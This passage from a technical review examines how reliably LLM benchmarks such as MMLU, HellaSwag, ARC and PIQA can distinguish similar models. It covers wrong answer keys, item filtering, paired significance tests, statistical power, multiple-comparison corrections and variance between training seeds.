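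Exam questions have a different weakness because people post them online. The *BenchMarker* search found 45% of its MMLU sample on the web, and the ten models averaged 85% on those items and 75% on the others. The posted questions may just be easier, but a curated dataset that happens to include more exam-preparation sites could raise a model's MMLU score without making it any better at the subjects.

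The AI company Imbue audited 11 datasets, mostly reading or reasoning tests, including ARC and HellaSwag. Ten annotators rated each of 1,000 questions, and Imbue trained a model on the ratings to predict the quality of the rest. Its staff also reread the questions that most of the tested models had missed and found 179 wrong answer keys across all the datasets. This method misses any wrong key that the models happened to match. On several of the datasets, all six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were close to perfect on clear, correctly keyed questions. Imbue concluded that scores on those datasets mainly reflected "how well a model matched idiosyncratic human answers to low-quality questions".

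### The arithmetic of the ceiling

Wrong keys affect a comparison in two ways, which a short formula keeps apart. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, p a model's accuracy on the sound items, and q the rate at which it matches the wrong keys. Its observed accuracy A is

A = (1 − e)p + eq

A model that knows every answer has p = 1 and q = 0, so it scores 1 − e. It can go higher only by giving wrong answers that match the key. For two models X and Y, the observed gap is

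A(X) − A(Y) = (1 − e)(p(X) − p(Y)) + e(q(X) − q(Y))

In the example below, e is 3.7%, the share of HellaSwag items where Claude preferred another ending. Model X scores one point higher than model Y on the sound items.

| Model | Accuracy on sound items (p) | Wrong keys matched (q) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 87.04% |
| Y | 89% | 10% | 86.08% |
| Y, matching more wrong keys | 89% | 40% | 87.19% |

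If both models match wrong keys equally often, the true gap of 1 point shrinks only slightly, to 0.96. The second term can distort the gap more. If Y matches 40% of the wrong keys, it scores 0.15 points above X even though it is worse on every kind of item that can be answered correctly.

A model could match a wrong answer key because it shares a common misconception or because it has memorised the test. Gema and colleagues suggest that memorisation may explain the results in professional law and formal logic, where models scored about as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, or better. But most of the flawed questions in both subjects have several correct answers, so a model can pick the keyed one without having seen the question before.

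The formula also works for flawed questions in general, with e as their share of the test and q as the rate at which a model matches the answer key on them. In MMLU, e is 6.49%, so a model that answered every sound question correctly and matched the key on a quarter of the flawed ones would score 95.1%. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since a good model can often guess what an unclear question means.

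The same reasoning casts doubt on the HellaSwag audit. Claude labelled 3.7% of items as having wrong keys and 21.1% as having two equally good endings. If those labels were right, even a perfect model would have to guess between the equally good endings, and it would score about 86%, or 88% if the two groups overlapped completely. But Qwen 2.5 32B scored 92% when it was shown all four endings together, and majority votes of crowd workers reached 95.6% in the original study. Either many of the "equally good" endings are a little worse than the keyed one, or people and models can recognise the ending that a human wrote.

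A ceiling effect can arise even when the answer key has no errors. Suppose a better dataset teaches a model to answer a tenth of the questions it used to miss. A model at 60% gains 4 points, while a model at 95% gains half a point. Both models correct the same share of their errors, but the half-point gain is much harder to tell from noise.

### Removing the items that every model solves

If the solved items are the main problem, one remedy is to delete them. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, did this for ARC and MMLU with a panel of seven large open models from different organisations. Before the main filtering, they removed exact duplicates and unusual subsets, such as the moral scenarios in MMLU. They then applied three criteria:

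- **Easy items.** All seven models answer correctly and give the right option a probability above 0.8. A random 10% of these items stay in, so that the test still includes some.
- **Probably leaked items.** All seven models do the same when they see only the options.
- **Near-duplicates.** A program turns each item into an embedding and groups those that lie very close together, then removes half of each group at random.

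| | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.4% | 35.0% |
| Probably leaked | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Near-duplicates | 12.6% | 3.3% |
| Total removed | 68.9% | 43.0% |
| Items left | 1,097 | 8,000 |

The categories overlap, so they add up to more than the total for ARC. Even in the supposedly harder ARC-Challenge, 55.1% of items were easy for all seven models. (The test for leaks is open to the objection that Balepur and colleagues raise, since a model may infer the question from the options.)

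The rankings barely changed. Across 29 models, Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.951 for ARC and 0.978 for MMLU. Ignoring ties, that means about 10 of the 406 pairs of models changed order on ARC and four or five on MMLU. But these models differed widely. The 11 with published ARC scores ranged from 73.8% to 93.9%. Models this different can be ranked without much precision, but two fine-tuned copies of one model are much harder to rank.

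Filtering also widens score gaps without adding evidence about which model is better. Qwen2-72B led Llama 3 8B by 5.6 points on the full ARC set, a net difference of about 198 items. On the filtered set it led by 10.9 points, but the net difference was only about 120 items. Removing items can still save computing time.

The method also does not remove wrong keys. Gupta and colleagues tried to find them, without satisfactory results, and they warn that the share of mislabelled items may rise after filtering. On MMLU, seven good models will rarely all agree with a wrong key, so nearly all the mislabelled items stay in while filtering removes 43% of the test. Their share, which Gema and colleagues found to be 1.42%, could grow to about 2.5%.

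### Three reasons for a small gap

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, two fine-tuned copies of one base model both answer 700 correctly, as practically any decent model would. Another 50 have a wrong key or no defensible answer, and both copies miss them. The remaining 250 could in principle distinguish the copies. But because the copies share all of their pretraining and most of their knowledge, they both get the same 140 right and the same 70 wrong. Their results differ on only 40 items. If one copy gets 22 of these right and the other gets the other 18, their scores differ by 0.4 percentage points.

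Harder questions help separate two models when most items are too easy, and a corrected answer key helps when items are impossible. Neither helps much when the models are alike. The small gap may then be accurate, and researchers have to decide whether the training data was likely to affect the abilities the test measures. They can't distinguish these situations from a single accuracy figure, but they can by comparing the item-level answers of the two models and a few unrelated ones.

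Judging by the audits, wrong answer keys matter least of the three for ARC and MMLU. Gupta and colleagues' panel found 64% of ARC and 35% of MMLU easy, whereas only about 1.4% of MMLU questions have wrong keys. HellaSwag is harder to judge because estimates of its flaws vary so much between auditors. Audits of this kind don't measure how similar two fine-tuned copies are, because that depends on which two are compared.

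### Where the strongest models stand, and why small models still differ

Flagship models now get most of these questions right. In *BenchMarker*, ten models, most of them from 2025, averaged 78% on HellaSwag, 79% on MMLU, 88% on ARC and about 90% on PIQA. These averages understate the best models because the ten varied widely in ability. Across all 12 benchmarks, some much harder than these four, GPT-5 averaged 88% and the weakest model 53%. On ARC-Challenge, the best base models in *No Second Run* score in the high 90s. For finished models, leading developers have mostly switched to harder tests.

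A test that no longer separates flagship models can still separate small ones, because how easy a question is depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues' filter removed 2,433 ARC questions, most of them because the large models all found them easy. The scores before and after filtering imply that Qwen2-72B had missed about 29 of the removed questions (1%), while Gemma 7B, a much smaller model from Google, had missed about 410 (17%).

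The eight small models that Chizhov and colleagues tested on HellaSwag also scored far below any plausible ceiling, between 41% and 70%, so the benchmark remains useful in experiments that train small models from scratch on different data. On MMLU, a weak model of this size may score close to 25%, the level expected from guessing, whatever its training data. When fine-tuned copies of a small base model score 60%, the ceiling does not explain a small gap between them, but the copies may still give the same answers to nearly all the questions.

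## Statistical theory: how small a difference each benchmark can detect

The two fine-tuned copies in the hypothetical 1,000-item test disagreed on 40 items, with a split of 22 to 18. Forty fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly about 64% of the time, so the result gives almost no reason to prefer the copy with the higher score. Whether a bigger test could show which copy is better depends on how many items it has and how often the copies disagree.

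### The uncertainty of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a very large, unseen collection of possible questions. The benchmark score estimates p, the model's accuracy on the whole collection. A different sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of this chance variation.

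The formula takes two steps. An item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its score (the average squared distance from p) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging N independent items divides the variance by N, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For a model that scores 82% on HellaSwag's 10,042 items, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/10,042), or 0.38 percentage points. About 95% of samples would give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or 0.75 points, of the model's true accuracy. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items.

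Madaan and colleagues found that the formula agreed with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the benchmark's items with replacement and measures how much the score varies. For the 7-billion-parameter models in their study, the average 95% margin of error on a single score was 0.9 points on HellaSwag, 2.0 on PIQA and 2.7 on ARC-Challenge.

### Comparing two published scores

A reader who has only two accuracy figures can treat their errors as independent. The variances then add up, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if two equally good models would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The threshold is

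1.96 × √2 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

| Benchmark | Plausible score | Items | Standard error of one score | Threshold for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74% | 14,042 | 0.37 points | 1.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 82% | 10,042 | 0.38 points | 1.1 points |
| ARC-Easy | 80% | 2,376 | 0.82 points | 2.3 points |
| PIQA | 80% | 1,838 | 0.93 points | 2.6 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 65% | 1,172 | 1.39 points | 3.9 points |

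By this standard, the difference between 82.0% and 82.4% on HellaSwag could easily be due to chance. But this calculation ignores whether the two models answered the same questions. Fine-tuned copies of a model normally do, which allows a more precise comparison.

### The paired comparison

A paired comparison tests two models on the same questions and compares their results item by item, so one model can't score higher just because it got easier questions.

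For each item, let D be +1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the number of items that only A gets right and b the number that only B gets right. The gap in accuracy is the average of D, which is (a − b)/N. The disagreement rate is d = (a + b)/N. Since D² is 1 on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere, the variance of D is

d − gap²

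For similar models the second term is negligible. A gap of 0.4 points squared is 0.000016, while d may be 0.06. This leaves

standard error of the gap ≈ √(d/N)

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score:

z = (a − b)/√(a + b)

The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The formula does not use items on which the models agree. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) traces this test to the statistician Quinn McNemar, who published it in 1947. The paper uses an exact version that treats each disagreement as a coin flip, as in the 40-item example. It also shows that deleting items on which two models agree, as filters for easy items mostly do, does not change the statistical evidence.

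The table below applies the paired test to the 82.0% and 82.4% scores. In every row, the second model answers 40 more items correctly than the first.

| Disagreement rate | Only the second model right | Only the first model right | z | Probability of a gap this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 170 | 130 | 2.31 | 2% |
| 6% | 321 | 281 | 1.63 | 10% |
| 10% | 522 | 482 | 1.26 | 21% |

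The difference between the same two scores is significant in the first row but not in the others. It stops being significant above about 416 disagreements, or 4.1% of the items. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from the published accuracies, so researchers need to release the item-level results or at least report a and b.

The unpaired test is equivalent to a paired test that assumes the two models make their mistakes independently. Two such models with 82% accuracy would disagree on 2 × 0.82 × 0.18, or about 30%, of the items, and putting d = 30% into the paired formula gives the same 1.1-point threshold as the unpaired formula. Similar models disagree on far fewer items than this.

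### How often similar models disagree

Few disagreement rates have been published for fine-tuned copies of a model, but research on model compression offers a rough guide. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which changes its outputs slightly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed versions of five chat models with the originals on all four benchmarks and counted the items whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The second column below gives the range for the paper's three 4-bit methods. The third gives an assumed rate for two fine-tuned copies, set near the top of each range or just above it because different training data may change a model more than compression does.

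| Benchmark | Measured disagreement, original vs 4-bit model | Assumed disagreement | Paired threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.7–5.5% | 6% | 0.5 points |
| MMLU | 4.1–10.9% | 8% | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Easy | 2.6–7.6% | 6% | 1.0 points |
| PIQA | 2.7–6.7% | 6% | 1.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.9–9.3% | 8% | 1.6 points |

The thresholds are about half the unpaired ones, or less. On ARC-Challenge, a disagreement rate of 8% means 94 items, and one copy would have to be right on at least 57 of them to reach the threshold.

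Disagreement rates can be higher. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models from public records, most of them involving older compression methods. On HellaSwag, the median disagreement rate was 4.5%, and a quarter of the comparisons exceeded 9.9%. On MMLU, the median was 14.0%, and a quarter exceeded 25.9%. At a 14% disagreement rate, the detection threshold for MMLU rises from 0.5 to 0.6 points.

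In 145 of the comparisons in the same records, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they disagreed on some items. In the most extreme case, on an MMLU subject with 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. Identical scores therefore do not prove that two models behave alike, and showing that training did no damage requires a different kind of test.

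Gains and losses roughly cancel because wrong answers change more often than right ones, even though a random change should spoil a right answer more easily than it repairs a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, the gap was 0.72 to 0.82 when the model was right but only 0.36 to 0.49 when it was wrong, and a small disturbance is more likely to reverse a narrow lead. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the largest Llama 2 model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers become correct, which roughly makes up for the losses.

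### Wang's two kinds of noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the uncertainty in a score into two parts. Question-sampling noise (Wang calls it data noise) comes from having one set of questions instead of another. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, for example because a program draws its answer at random from the model's probabilities. The two variances add up to the total:

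total variance = question-sampling variance + prediction variance

Running more attempts at each question and averaging them reduces prediction noise but leaves question-sampling noise as it was.

Wang measured these quantities with an all-pairs method, which runs a paired comparison on every two models tested on a benchmark. Across more than 100,000 pairs, the total variance of the difference was usually close to p(1 − p), half of what independent errors would give. Since the paired variance is approximately d, two ordinary models at 82% on HellaSwag should disagree on about 15% of the items.

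This is because questions vary in difficulty. If two models each have a probability u of answering a question correctly, they disagree on it with probability 2u(1 − u). If all questions were equally hard, u would equal p everywhere and the disagreement rate would be 2p(1 − p), the figure for independent errors. But models of similar strength nearly always get some questions right and nearly always get others wrong, and they rarely disagree on either kind. Wang describes this pattern with a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most values of u lie near 0 or 1. Averaging 2u(1 − u) over that distribution gives p(1 − p).

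| Relationship between the two models | Disagreement on HellaSwag | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 30% | 1.1 points |
| Wang's rule for ordinary pairs | 15% | 0.8 points |
| Assumed rate for fine-tuned copies | 6% | 0.5 points |

The noise in comparisons between fine-tuned copies of one base model can be well below what Wang's rule predicts, because the rule assumes that each model's answer is a separate random draw. Two copies share nearly everything they learned in pretraining, including which option they prefer on most items and by how much. If the most probable option is taken as the answer, the copies can differ only on items where fine-tuning has changed which option is most probable. Wang also expects less noise in controlled experiments on similar models.

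Two models trained from scratch on different data share no weights, so Wang's rule is safer for them. The rule gives a threshold of about 1.0 points for the four best pretraining mixtures in *RegMix-D*, whose HellaSwag scores were within half a point of each other. Wang also reports an exception for weak models. When they score near chance on tests that allow guessing, such as MMLU, the noise is closer to the figure for independent errors.

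In most of Wang's measurements, prediction noise was larger than question-sampling noise, so averaging several answers per question would help a great deal. This advice applies less directly to the four benchmarks here because their usual scoring compares probabilities and involves no random draw, but that doesn't make the scores more precise overall. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions where the probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance per question is 1/4 whether the model draws one answer at random or always takes the likelier one, but it falls to 1/12 if the score is the probability itself. Picking the top option removes the random draw but discards information by rounding every probability to 0 or 1. Wang similarly found that making answers less random on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, reduced prediction noise but increased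 question-sampling noise, leaving the total about the same.

### Statistical power

The thresholds above answer only half of the question. If the true difference between two models lies exactly on the threshold, random error will push the measured difference below it half the time. Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and Miller derives the smallest difference that meets this aim. In the paired case, with one answer per item, it is

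(1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/N)

The extra 0.84 standard errors raise the probability of detecting a real difference from 50% to 80%. With the disagreement rates assumed above, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 0.7 points on HellaSwag and MMLU, 1.4 on ARC-Easy, 1.6 on PIQA and 2.3 on ARC-Challenge.

If the true gap between the models scoring 82.0% and 82.4% is 0.4 points, and the models disagree on 6% of items, a statistical test on HellaSwag has a 37% chance of detecting the gap. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 29,000 items, roughly three times the size of the validation set. The smaller benchmarks are much further from the size they would need. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example of detecting a 3-point difference. ARC-Challenge just meets that minimum, but it would need about 25,000 questions to detect a half-point difference.

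Kübler and colleagues point out that no single number of items guarantees a given statistical power, because power also depends on how often the two models disagree. The more they disagree, the harder it is to detect a gap of a given size. A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how often models disagree on it. In Singh's data, compressed models disagreed with the originals on 4.8% of items in GPQA, a very hard science test, but on 14.0% in MMLU.

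Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. If a selection method truly improves ARC-Challenge by 0.5 points and the copies disagree on 8% of items, the test has a power of about 9%. Most teams that tried the method would find nothing significant. The few that did would report a difference of at least 1.6 points, the smallest that passes the threshold, and so exaggerate the effect more than threefold. About one in 18 significant results would favour the worse model. If journals and conferences prefer significant results, readers will mostly see the exaggerated ones. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these tests, cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues that found standard language-processing test sets too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

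### Testing many methods on many benchmarks

A typical study of data selection compares several methods with a random baseline on several benchmarks. Five methods and four benchmarks give 20 comparisons. If none of the methods has any effect, on average one comparison will still be significant at the 5% level. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 64%. They are not independent, because all five methods share a baseline. If the random subset used to train the baseline happens to produce a weak model, every method looks good.

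A team that reports only its best variant also tends to overstate what the method achieves, even if it runs no significance test. Suppose ten methods are equally good and each pair of resulting models disagrees on 8% of ARC-Challenge questions. The highest of the ten scores will still be about 0.9 points above their average.

Holm's procedure, a common correction, sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/K, the next below 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. This keeps the chance of any false result below 5%. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0025, which raises the ARC-Challenge threshold from 1.6 to 2.5 points. The *evalci* library applies the correction to every pair of models, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict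 and limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones.

Another option is to pool the wins and losses from several benchmarks and run one test on the total, as Kübler and colleagues do. This works well when a change affects all the benchmarks in the same direction, but it can miss a loss on only one of them. They add a second test based on the largest drop on any single benchmark, and a third that combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. They ran these tests on a suite of six newer benchmarks with 25,282 items. Compressing part of the memory that Llama 3.1 8B uses while it runs lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. Repeating the evaluation of the unchanged model altered 1.3% of the results because of tiny rounding differences, but produced no significant loss.

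The study's best-known claim is that the tests can detect a drop of 0.3 points, based on a pooled p-value of 0.025 for Llama 3.3 70B on 20,282 items. But the study tested 13 compressed models, and this result would not be significant after Holm's correction across all of them. The general method is sound, and the 0.79-point loss would easily remain significant, but the 0.3-point result is better treated as suggestive.

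### Related items and rank intervals

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent. That assumption fails when several questions concern the same passage, because a model that misunderstands the passage may miss all of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related items as a unit. For a paired comparison the formula is

standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ over groups [ Σ over items in the group (D − average D) ]² )

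If models do unusually well or badly on whole groups of questions, the inner sums become large and the error grows. If results within a group are unrelated, the error stays about the same. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error of a model's score was three times the simple one, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. Miller gives no such figure for the four benchmarks here. HellaSwag may be affected where several items come from the same video or article, and MMLU's 57 subjects are an obvious grouping.

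Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show the effect of MMLU's subjects in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. They calculate rank intervals, the range of places each model could plausibly hold. They test each model against every other model, apply Holm's correction, and count how many are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. If three models in a field of 15 are significantly better than a given model and seven are significantly worse, that model could rank anywhere from fourth to eighth.

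Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to 15 models, using 100 questions from each subject and 100 different wordings of the prompt. When they counted every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. But this produces 570,000 observations from only 5,700 questions, and they warn that counting this way generally understates the uncertainty. When they used the 57 subjects as units, the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been in fourth place. When they used the prompt wordings as units, the models were clearly distinguishable again, even with only 57 wordings, so differences between subjects were the larger source of uncertainty.

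The item-level analysis tests which model is better on these specific questions, while the subject-level analysis tests whether the advantage would carry over to subjects that MMLU doesn't include. If fine-tuning on a curated dataset raises scores in law and history but lowers them in chemistry, a researcher may have good evidence for a gain on MMLU but much weaker evidence for a gain in general knowledge.

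Results for single subjects are even less informative. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, compared 15 models of various sizes from different developers and found no statistically detectable differences on abstract algebra, although the models did separate into groups on high school macroeconomics. Their other paper found almost no detectable differences in virology. If two fine-tuned copies disagree on 8% of a 100-question subject, their scores must differ by at least 5.5 points to be statistically significant, so many of the gaps in a table of 57 subject scores will be noise.

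Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin in advance, such as 2 points on MMLU, and testing whether the difference exceeds it. For data curation, a 2-point margin would exclude most reported gains. A smaller margin may be reasonable if the improvement costs nothing, but the choice is a practical judgement.

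### Does sampling error matter if the questions never change?

One objection to this analysis is that every team uses the same 10,042 HellaSwag items rather than drawing a new sample. On this view, a model that gets 40 more items right than another is better on HellaSwag, and there is nothing left to estimate. Madaan and colleagues make a more practical version of the argument. Variation between training runs that differ only in random seed is usually well below the 95% interval from question sampling, and they consider it closer to what researchers need when comparing two data mixtures.

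Wang replies that a fixed set is the right target only when the questions themselves matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are published or a famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody needs a model to complete HellaSwag's particular WikiHow passages, so the score is useful only as evidence about other text. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model repeated its own answers on every run, the second would not be reliably better at the subject.

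The reply is convincing for claims about ability, but treating the questions as a random sample is still a simplification. HellaSwag and PIQA were both built with adversarial filtering, so it is hard to say what larger collection of questions either test represents. The paired test depends less on random sampling than it may seem to. Wang shows that the same formula follows if the questions are fixed and, when neither model is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Even without assuming a larger collection of questions, one still needs a reason to think that a split of 321 to 281 is more than luck.

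Madaan and colleagues are right that question sampling is only one source of error. Retraining on the same data could change which questions two models disagree on, and the formulas in this section can't estimate how many would change. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On HellaSwag, the share of these pairs that differed significantly was below the test's 5% error rate. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, it was above 5%. A paired test on that benchmark could therefore correctly show that one model is better than another, even though the seed alone caused the difference.

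## Experiments that repeat the same training run

A paired test can show that one model beats another on a benchmark, but not that the difference comes from their training data. Two models trained on the same data would also answer some questions differently, because the training program sets the initial weights at random and shuffles the training text. A number called the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the text. Researchers measure the resulting variation by repeating a training run with only the seed changed.

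### Ten models with different initial weights

The 2024 study by Madaan and colleagues is the main reference for the four benchmarks. They pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They saved 21 checkpoints (copies of the model at intervals during training) from each run, computed the standard deviation of the ten scores at every checkpoint, and averaged these standard deviations across checkpoints.

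If s is this standard deviation, two methods that are equally good will differ by more than

1.96 × √2 × s/√k

only 5% of the time, where k is the number of runs per method. The last three columns give this threshold in points.

| Benchmark | Final mean score | Seed standard deviation | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
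| PIQA | 76.9% | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 25.9% | 0.57 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Two runs of an identical recipe can easily end up two points apart on ARC-Challenge. HellaSwag scores vary much less. At the final checkpoint alone, their standard deviation was 0.12 points, which would lower the single-run threshold to 0.3 points. But this estimate comes from only ten runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.22.

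The MMLU figure comes from models that were still scoring near chance, so we can infer little from it about a model that scores 70%. For ARC-Challenge and two other tests, Madaan and colleagues found that the variation stayed fairly constant as scores rose, and they suggest the estimates may hold for longer training. Their runs were short by current standards, and they didn't vary the order of the data.

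### Data order and late checkpoints

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with the data in different orders. They also compared scores between checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, the highest and lowest ARC-Challenge accuracy differed by 1.7 points, or about 20 questions. A team that stopped training slightly earlier or later could have reported a noticeably different score for the same model.

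Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more late in training also varied more between runs. The variation among late checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in seed noise and 86% of those in data-order noise. Any training run can provide these checkpoints, so Heineman and colleagues use them instead of repeating the training. This works for identifying noisy benchmarks but is less reliable for checking a particular result, because all the checkpoints of one run share the same initial weights and most of the same training. Late checkpoints could agree closely even if the whole run happened to turn out badly.

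Fixing the seed doesn't make a training run exactly repeatable. *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of how to choose answers from retrieved documents, repeated one run with the same seed and training file, and the score moved by 0.10 points because of rounding differences and other details of execution. Changing the seed that generated the training data gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.54 points.

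### Which items flip

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, studied individual items instead of whole benchmarks. They took ten checkpoints from each run in a public set of 410-million-parameter models pretrained with eight different seeds, and measured how much each item's score varied across seeds at the same checkpoint. An item that half the runs answer correctly has more room to vary than one that nearly all of them miss, so they also divided this variation by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the item's average score.

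| Benchmark | Items analysed | Median variation per item | After adjusting for p | Median margin (nats per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2,029 | 0.261 | 0.62 | 0.003 |
| PIQA | 837 | 0.208 | 0.48 | 0.031 |
| ARC-Challenge | 549 | 0.179 | 0.42 | 0.012 |
| MMLU | 13,732 | 0.071 | 0.20 | 0.404 |

HellaSwag items vary most. Haupt and colleagues attribute this to the margin between the correct answer and its strongest distractor, which they measured in nats (units of natural log-probability) per character on correctly answered items. On HellaSwag, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the distractor, so a small change in the model can reverse their order. The median margin on MMLU is more than a hundred times as large.

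Near-chance scores explain only a little of this contrast, since adjusting for p reduces the difference in variation between HellaSwag and MMLU from 3.7-fold to 3.1-fold. But it is not certain what the MMLU figures measure, because the paper's main text defines variation on the probability of the correct answer, while its appendix defines it on right-or-wrong scores. A model that can't answer a question may give each letter a probability of about 25% whatever the seed, so its probabilities would barely change even if its top choice changed from run to run. The MMLU scores of the near-chance models that Madaan and colleagues trained varied by 0.57 points, more than the 0.37 points that independent guesses on 14,042 questions would produce.

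Answer length is a more serious problem, and Haupt and colleagues don't correct for it. HellaSwag's WikiHow endings average 41 tokens, or very roughly 180 characters, so a margin of 0.003 nats per character adds up to about 0.5 nats over the whole ending. They describe the answers as single tokens, which suggests that they scored MMLU by answer letter. If so, an MMLU answer is one character long and its total margin is 0.4 nats, about the same as HellaSwag's. Dividing by length also shrinks the effect of a new seed on the score, so a small margin per character isn't necessarily easy to reverse. It would be fairer to compare each margin with how much it typically changes between seeds.

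Comparing items within one benchmark avoids some of this problem. On MMLU, items with narrower margins varied more (a correlation of −0.57), but on HellaSwag the correlation was only −0.08. Haupt and colleagues suggest that adversarial filtering left nearly all HellaSwag items with narrow margins, so there is little difference between them to detect. The result could equally mean that margins per character don't explain why HellaSwag answers flip. The study is good evidence that many HellaSwag answers change with the seed, at least in small models, but weaker evidence about why.

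These changes are also less random than the paper implies. It treats an adjusted value above 0.32 as more than chance variation, but that baseline applies to an average of ten answers. Its formula measures variation in single answers, for which coin flips would give a value of about 1, well above HellaSwag's 0.62.

### How unstable items give a stable average

HellaSwag has the least stable items in one study and the most stable score in the other. This is partly because Haupt and colleagues excluded items with an average score below 10% or above 90%. That filter removed about four-fifths of HellaSwag, mostly items on which nearly all the runs give the same result, but very few MMLU items.

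The rest is a matter of averaging. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, gives the formula for a benchmark of N items. If a share εᵢ of training runs gets item i wrong, and the items flip independently of one another, then

variance of the score = (1/N²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Two runs get different items right, but most of these differences cancel out in the total score. If every HellaSwag item varied as much as the median in the table, the standard deviation of the whole score would be 0.261/√10,042, or 0.26 points. The same calculation for ARC-Challenge gives 0.179/√1,172, or 0.52 points. Its items vary less, but it has only about a ninth as many. These are rough figures from small models, but the order of the two benchmarks matches that of the measured values, 0.21 and 0.80.

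Jordan tested the formula by training small image classifiers 60,000 times and scoring them on 10,000 photographs. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. But for much shorter training, it predicted 0.22 and the measured value was 0.56. The extra variation arises when a seed makes a run do better, or worse, on many items at once. Something similar may have happened with the near-chance models on MMLU. If one run picks C more often and another picks B more often, thousands of answers change together, and the score changes too unless both letters are correct equally often.

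### Repeated fine-tuning

Apart from the *LODESTAR* runs, the language-model results so far concern pretraining from scratch. Fine-tuned copies start from the same base model, which leaves less to chance, but the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights still vary. LoRA, a common method that freezes the base model and trains small added matrices, sets some of those matrices to random values at the start.

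In 2020, as Jordan recounts, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large many times and substantially improved its validation scores just by keeping the best run. Jordan later found that some BERT-Large runs really were better than others, but that choosing the best run of the smaller BERT-Base would mostly have selected a model that was lucky on the validation questions.

Recent LoRA studies often report little variation between seeds. *Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using several variants of LoRA and three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the average score on commonsense tests was between 0.11 and 0.52 points. *Beyond Higher Rank* (2025) found standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.63 points for ordinary LoRA in a similar experiment. Scores on single benchmarks vary more than these averages. The average typically covers eight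 tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA and both parts of ARC. If the eight scores vary independently and by the same amount, each will vary almost three times as much as their average.

Some training methods are far less stable. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) studied training in which several computers each hold part of the data. One of its baseline methods had a standard deviation of 9.55 points on PIQA over three trials, which probably means that at least one run failed.

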